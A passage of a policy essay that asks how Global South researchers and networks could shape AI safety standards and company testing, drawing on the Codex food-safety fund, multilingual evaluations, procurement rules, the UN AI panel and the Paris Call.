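Independent reviews found that attendance by poorer countries had clearly increased, but evidence of their influence was much weaker. Some delegates arrived without an agreed national position because nobody at home had studied the drafts, and some countries attended less once their support ended. Growing food exports may partly explain the rise in attendance, because they gave governments their own reasons to go.

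FAO and WHO redesigned the fund in 2016. It now mostly gives countries two- or three-year grants to build a national Codex committee that can study drafts, consult scientists and farmers, and decide the country's position. Ghana, Kyrgyzstan, Madagascar and Senegal received the first grants. The new approach reaches fewer countries at a time, but it pays for the preparation that was missing before.

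The fund's best example of influence was a laboratory survey it supported, which tested about 1,500 sorghum samples from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan for mould toxins. One of the more common was sterigmatocystin, which few food regulators monitored. In 2016 the expert committee that advises Codex assessed this toxin and found a possible health concern for Africans who eat a lot of sorghum. The survey helped change what the experts examined, although a legal limit on the toxin would have been a further step.

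An AI standards fund should therefore pay for evidence first, and then for delegates to travel and present it. The equivalent of the sorghum samples might be a few thousand chatbot answers in Hausa and Amharic, graded by native speakers. A delegate could use these to show a working group how often an automated grader fails, and propose a sentence for the standard that corrects the problem. Without such evidence, the delegate can only ask for more attention to African languages, which most members will support and then forget.

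### The New Delhi commitments

Companies can change their tests much faster than a committee can publish a standard. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, frontier developers promised to share usage data and support tests in more languages under the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission said that all the developers had agreed to both, according to Digital Watch's transcript.

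In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, Tewari and Hickok (2026) report from a meeting of governance specialists that no independent international institution has a mandate to assess whether companies and countries keep their voluntary commitments. There also appears to be no official record of compliance with the New Delhi promises.

Compliance is hard to judge from company announcements because some of this work was already under way. Anthropic began publishing usage figures by country in September 2025. Two months later OpenAI released IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, written with 261 Indian experts. Both companies could continue as before and say they were keeping their commitments. Showing that the commitments had an effect would require finding a language, country or kind of test that a company added after February 2026 and would probably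 not have added otherwise.

The Global South Network could do this cheaply by publishing a yearly table that lists, for each company, the languages tested, whether native speakers wrote and graded the questions, and whether the tests covered safety or only general knowledge. For example, a model could do well on IndQA, which measures understanding of Indian food, law and literature, and still help someone commit fraud in Tamil.

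A stronger case of outside research changing a company's tests dates from 2024, two years before the summit. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-4o included results in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. OpenAI had worked with outside researchers and native speakers, who translated two English tests, one of science questions and one that measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They also wrote a new reading comprehension test. GPT-4o answered about 75% of the Hausa science questions correctly, compared with about 26% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

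The collaboration changed what OpenAI measured and published. There is no sign that the results affected the decision to release the model. The improvement in Hausa came mainly from a more capable model. Two of the collaborators, Israel Azime and Jesujoba Alabi, later worked on *AfriGuard*. Both were based at a German university, so the case is better evidence for the value of African expertise than for the influence of African institutions.

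### Public procurement

A government that buys an AI system can demand safety tests without waiting for international agreement. For a medical system, its tender could require test results in the languages patients speak, a repeat test after each major update, and the right to publish a summary. A supplier that signs the contract is then legally bound by these terms. At the launch of the Global South Network, Urvashi Aneja called procurement an important lever for countries that want to shape the market. The specialists at Tewari and Hickok's meeting also recommended using the buying power of large institutions.

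In Chile, local researchers helped write the government's terms for buying AI. GobLab, a public-policy laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, worked with the national purchasing agency, ChileCompra, on standard tender documents for data-science and AI projects. The documents make bias, transparency and data protection part of the purchasing process. The researchers clearly influenced a government text, but showing that they changed the AI systems themselves would require evidence from the contracts, such as a supplier that corrected a biased model or lost a bid because of one.

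Somebody also has to check what suppliers submit. A purchasing officer can confirm that a test report is attached but may not notice that the supplier translated the test questions by machine. A regional network could train a few reviewers to look for such problems, and several governments could share those reviewers. The people who draft the requirements should not be the only ones paid for the tests, or suppliers will reasonably suspect them of creating work for themselves.

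Procurement has less influence over systems that nobody buys, such as a free chatbot that patients may use on their own phones or a system donated to a ministry without a tender. Small countries also have little bargaining power. Malawi alone could not make a large company produce a new safety test, but ten health ministries that issued the same requirements might. They could keep separate budgets and still accept one another's test results, which would save the company money and give it a reason to cooperate.

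### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations includes nearly every country but has little power over companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue in which governments and other groups discuss how to govern it. The panel is not allowed to recommend particular policies, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs, so any effect depends on what governments do afterwards.

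Critics question how representative the panel is. *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion piece in Envoy Magazine, says that more than two-thirds of the members come from the Global North or have dual nationality there. This figure probably exaggerates the imbalance, because it counts a scientist with Kenyan and British passports as Northern. The piece also objects that most members work for Northern institutions or multinational companies, and this objection is more relevant to building capacity. A Nigerian professor at an American university may understand Nigeria well, but her place on the panel gives no Nigerian laboratory new staff or experience.

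The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Participation Challenge Facing the UN Global Dialogue on AI* criticised the online consultations that preceded it. More than 600 people registered for one consultation and about 300 for another, and each speaker had three minutes. Hearing all 600 would have taken 30 hours, so the organisers had to choose who spoke. Data Privacy Brasil objected that they published no selection criteria, and that many people who had registered to speak at the 12 May session never appeared on the list. It proposed clear rules for selecting speakers and priority for joint statements by coalitions.

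These proposals are sensible, but a fairer list of speakers would still show only who was present. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for stronger Global South participation in AI governance discussions* (2026) reports that Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights group, spoke in March and asked for greater participation by developing countries. According to Digital Futures Lab, the Global South Network sent a written submission in May asking for safety infrastructure designed for local conditions and independent evaluators who don't rely on what companies report about themselves. The fairest test of the Network's influence would be whether these requests appear in the chairs' summary and the panel's reports, and then in a government's budget. No one has yet traced such a budget line to the Dialogue.

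Even successful negotiators may not gain much if their own governments don't follow through. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, the first binding international agreement of its kind. Okolo and Raji found that none of the five had signed it by July 2025. Their diplomats may have improved the text, but the treaty had not yet given their own citizens any new protection.

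### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

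Only six governments were involved in the agreement, so hardly any of the Global South had a formal part in it. It is also less than a month old, which is too recent to judge its effect fairly. The promise of outside testing could still help regional teams, because they can now ask the companies that signed what counts as appropriate. A good request would name the model, the languages and dangers to be tested, and who would do the testing. A company that refused would at least have to explain why its promise doesn't cover testing in a language such as Swahili.

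The alerts will help only countries that have someone ready to receive them. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. In countries without such arrangements, a regional network could pass warnings to hospitals and regulators and send reports of local incidents back to the companies.

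### Does market size decide everything?

A sceptic would say that good research has little influence on standards or company practice. Okolo and Raji argue that large companies set standards in practice, because other countries have to use the models these companies build. The European Union can also spread its rules abroad, because companies that want to sell to its 450 million people often find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. Malawi has no frontier model and no large market, so it cannot influence standards in either of these ways.

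Much of the evidence supports this objection. OpenAI made IndQA for India, which was already ChatGPT's second-largest market, and no similar project exists for Chichewa. Large countries can also send more people to prepare standards. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* (2025), more than 600 people attended China's national AI standards week in July 2025, which is more than twice the usual attendance at the international plenary. Chinese policy set a target of taking part in at least 20 international standards by 2026 (SESEC, 2026).

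But size doesn't fully explain who has influence inside the ISO and IEC committee. Ireland, with about five million people, holds four of the 19 leadership posts, as many as the United States, while China holds one. Singapore, with about six million, is writing the specification for testing generative AI. Both countries are rich, and Ireland hosts the European offices of many technology companies, so their success offers limited encouragement to Malawi. Still, it suggests that a few experts with secure jobs and several years to spend on one subject can achieve more than we would expect from the size of their country's market, though most poorer countries have too few such experts.

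Market power also matters less for small changes to a test than for decisions about releasing a frontier model. A company has good reason to accept a better way of grading Hausa answers because it costs little and may prevent an embarrassing failure. Regional research is most likely to influence a company when the change it proposes is cheap and the evidence is hard to get elsewhere.

Regional researchers can sometimes influence companies through standards adopted in larger markets. The ISO and IEC committee works with the European committee that is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, and they develop or vote on some documents together. If a team in Kano got its rule on human grading into an international text that Europe then adopted, companies would have a reason to follow it whatever the size of the Nigerian market. The team would have to choose one draft, supply the data and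 wording, and keep the same person on it until the vote. For most networks, that would be a better use of a year's standards budget than sending different people to six conferences.
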